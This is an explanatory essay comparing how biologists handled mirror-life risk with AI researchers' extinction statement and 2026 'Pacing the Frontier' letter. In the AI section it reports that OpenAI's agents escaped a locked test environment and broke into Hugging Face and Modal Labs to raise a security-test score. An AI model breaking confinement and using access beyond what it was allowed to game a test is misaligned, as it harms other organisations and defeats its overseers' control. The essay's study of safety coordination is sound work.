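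Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, looked into the danger of mirror cells with money from Open Philanthropy, the AI safety funder. In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't find one, so he asked ecologists and immunologists, hoping they would. By early 2024 a group of experts was systematically trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

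The immunologist Timothy Hand, for example, was not worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the steps that come before antibodies. Certain immune cells have to detect an invader and take hold of it, and they do both with molecules that fit only one of the two mirror forms. If those steps failed, the body might never mount a proper defence.

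In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) in *Science*. Most of them were sceptical at first, they write, but they now think that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants while escaping many of the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. The accompanying technical report's authors include 16 members of national academies and two Nobel laureates, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Some of the authors had received a grant of several million dollars in 2019 to build mirror cells.

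Adamala and colleagues' evidence is indirect, since there is no mirror bacterium to study. It includes experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies, and the finding that some ordinary bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no mirror form. They asked that nobody try to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or of the proteins a mirror cell would need. They did not ask for new limits on the individual mirror molecules that chemists make for possible drugs.

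Everyone appears to have complied. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be trying to make mirror organisms. Scientists involved in the warning wrote in Think Global Health that all such research has stopped, as far as they know. But very few people had to stop, and they gave up little. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* describes interest in the organisms as academic and says chemists can already make the useful molecules without them.

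### What meetings, funders and governments did next

In 2025, participants at a conference for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have refused to pay for work aimed at mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

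Governments have mostly made promises. In July 2026 Britain committed to working towards identifying and reducing the risks of mirror life, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter by biosecurity organisations. The newsletter also describes a joint statement by an American and a Chinese arms control organisation that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for international "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible. None of this is a legal ban, and in February 2026 a biosecurity expert told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not put even a narrow moratorium in place.

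This activity has also had organized support. People who wrote the warning set up a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which requested a workshop at the National Academies in September 2025. It also helped pay for an event the next month that drew more than 125 people, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). The fund provides staff support for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which is drafting recommendations. This doesn't make the concern less sincere, but it shows that keeping a subject on a field's agenda takes money and full-time staff.

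Some scientists still doubt the danger. Andrew Ellington, a biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete and survive poorly, and he later ranked them about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity. Others point out that some sugars on cell surfaces already occur in both mirror forms and that the immune system recognises both. Participants quoted in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) said that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was missing.

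People who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree on where to stop. At that workshop Ellington himself suggested that a mirror ribosome, which a cell would use to make mirror proteins, might be a red line. Others want to build one because it could produce medicines more cheaply. Scientists easily agreed not to make a mirror organism, which hardly anyone needs, but began to disagree when they were asked to forgo something useful.

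Nobody appears to have surveyed ordinary biologists about mirror life. Most may have no view of it, so it would be more accurate to say that a small specialty, rather than biology as a whole, took up the risk. But the people in that specialty formed firm views because they had spent months looking for reasons to reject the conclusion.

### What AI researchers have signed

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no evidence and no request for anyone to act differently.

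Even if all 350 signers had been among the 18,459 researchers AI Impacts contacted that autumn, they would have made up less than 2% of the total, and many were executives or academics from other fields. AI Impacts' respondents were no more pessimistic in October 2023 than in 2022. They might have been less pessimistic without the statement, but it evidently did not transform opinion in the field. The statement did show that prominent AI researchers were willing to mention extinction in public, which may have made it easier for others to do so.

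The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* says that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Its signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that work. They say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

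A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training because of this. The signers therefore had a real incident to consider, though the letter's argument depends on a forecast about automated research.

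SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers of the open letter on the first day. Five days later, Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines, a newer AI company. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a statement in which OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company.

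The signers are well under 1% of all employees at these companies, because Google's parent alone employs more than 150,000 people, but most of those employees have nothing to do with advanced AI. It is hard to say how many work closely enough on AI to be natural signers. If 10,000 do, about 13% signed, and if 20,000 do, under 7% signed. The number of signers equals about 1.3% of the 99,516 researchers in the wider field whom O'Donovan and colleagues contacted, and some signers are not researchers.

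Signatures do not show what non-signers think. Some will have disagreed with the letter, and others will have agreed but disliked the wording, worried about their jobs, never seen it or had no opinion. A signature also doesn't prove that the signer has a firm view, particularly if their boss signed too. When 1,171 people had signed, only 76 had added a personal comment, though the rest may have had good reasons for signing.

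A comment by John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, suggests a better way to judge the letter. He wrote that he signed because it helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge is the opposite of pluralistic ignorance, because each person knows that the others share the concern and that they know it is shared. A worried engineer at OpenAI can now mention the subject at lunch and point to her own chief scientist's name on the letter.

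### Four conditions, applied to AI

The biologists' efforts had several things in common that may explain why colleagues went along with them.

| Case | Hazard | Insiders | Request | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Inventors of the method | Wait for a meeting | Months of delay, before there was an industry |
| Bird flu, 2012 | One line of research on one virus | People who did the research | Stop for 60 days | Their own main projects, for a year |
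| Mirror life, 2024 | One kind of organism | People who had hoped to build it | Do not build it | Almost none |
| AI statement, 2023 | Extinction, by any route | Leading researchers and executives | None | None |
| AI letter, 2026 | Automated research that outruns control | Chief scientists and a chief executive | Government help to develop tools | None yet, but potentially enormous |

Three cases can't prove that these conditions matter, especially since people remember them because scientists acted. The history of mirror life adds a little evidence. The 1992 warning named much the same hazard as the 2024 one but had almost no effect, so naming a specific hazard is not enough. By 2024 the technology was closer, and some of the people giving the warning had wanted to build the organism.

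AI has respected insiders, though they disagree with each other, as the Nobel laureates at Asilomar did. A bigger difference is that Berg and his colleagues stopped the experiments they were warning about, while most signers of the AI letters kept building AI. The signers can fairly reply that a company that stops alone may only fall behind. Still, colleagues who see them keep working have less reason to change their own plans.

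The hazard is harder to specify in AI. Biologists can list the parts of a mirror cell and argue about which one nobody should make. AI researchers have no such list, because the same training methods produce a useful assistant and, if the worried researchers are right, a system people can't control. Automated AI research is the most specific target so far, but companies already automate some of it, and nobody has agreed on how much is too much.

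AI researchers have tried making a limited request. In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's best model for at least six months, about as long as the recombinant DNA pause. Bengio and Russell signed it, but no leading company announced that it would comply. The letter listed many dangers, from propaganda to loss of control, and this vagueness may have contributed, but the commercial risk of pausing seems a better explanation. A company that paused could lose customers and investors to a rival, which was a greater threat than the delayed publication a biologist faced in 1974.

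The number of researchers also affects whether a voluntary pause can work. About 40 researchers could speak for much of the work on how bird flu spreads, and only a handful of groups had wanted to build mirror cells. Machine learning has tens of thousands of researchers, and many can download a capable model and modify it at home. A pause that covered 95% of them might still fail. This is less of a problem for the largest models, because only a few companies can afford to train them.

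AI researchers could start with a request that is easy to meet, as the mirror-life scientists did. After the break-ins of July 2026, for example, they could ask every laboratory to have someone outside the team check that the test environment can't reach the internet before testing a model's hacking skills. The hazard is specific, the check might take a day, and a company would gain little by refusing. The request would do nothing about automated AI research, and a laboratory could comply without anyone there forming a view on extinction. But before each test, the people running it would have to consider what their model might do if it got out.
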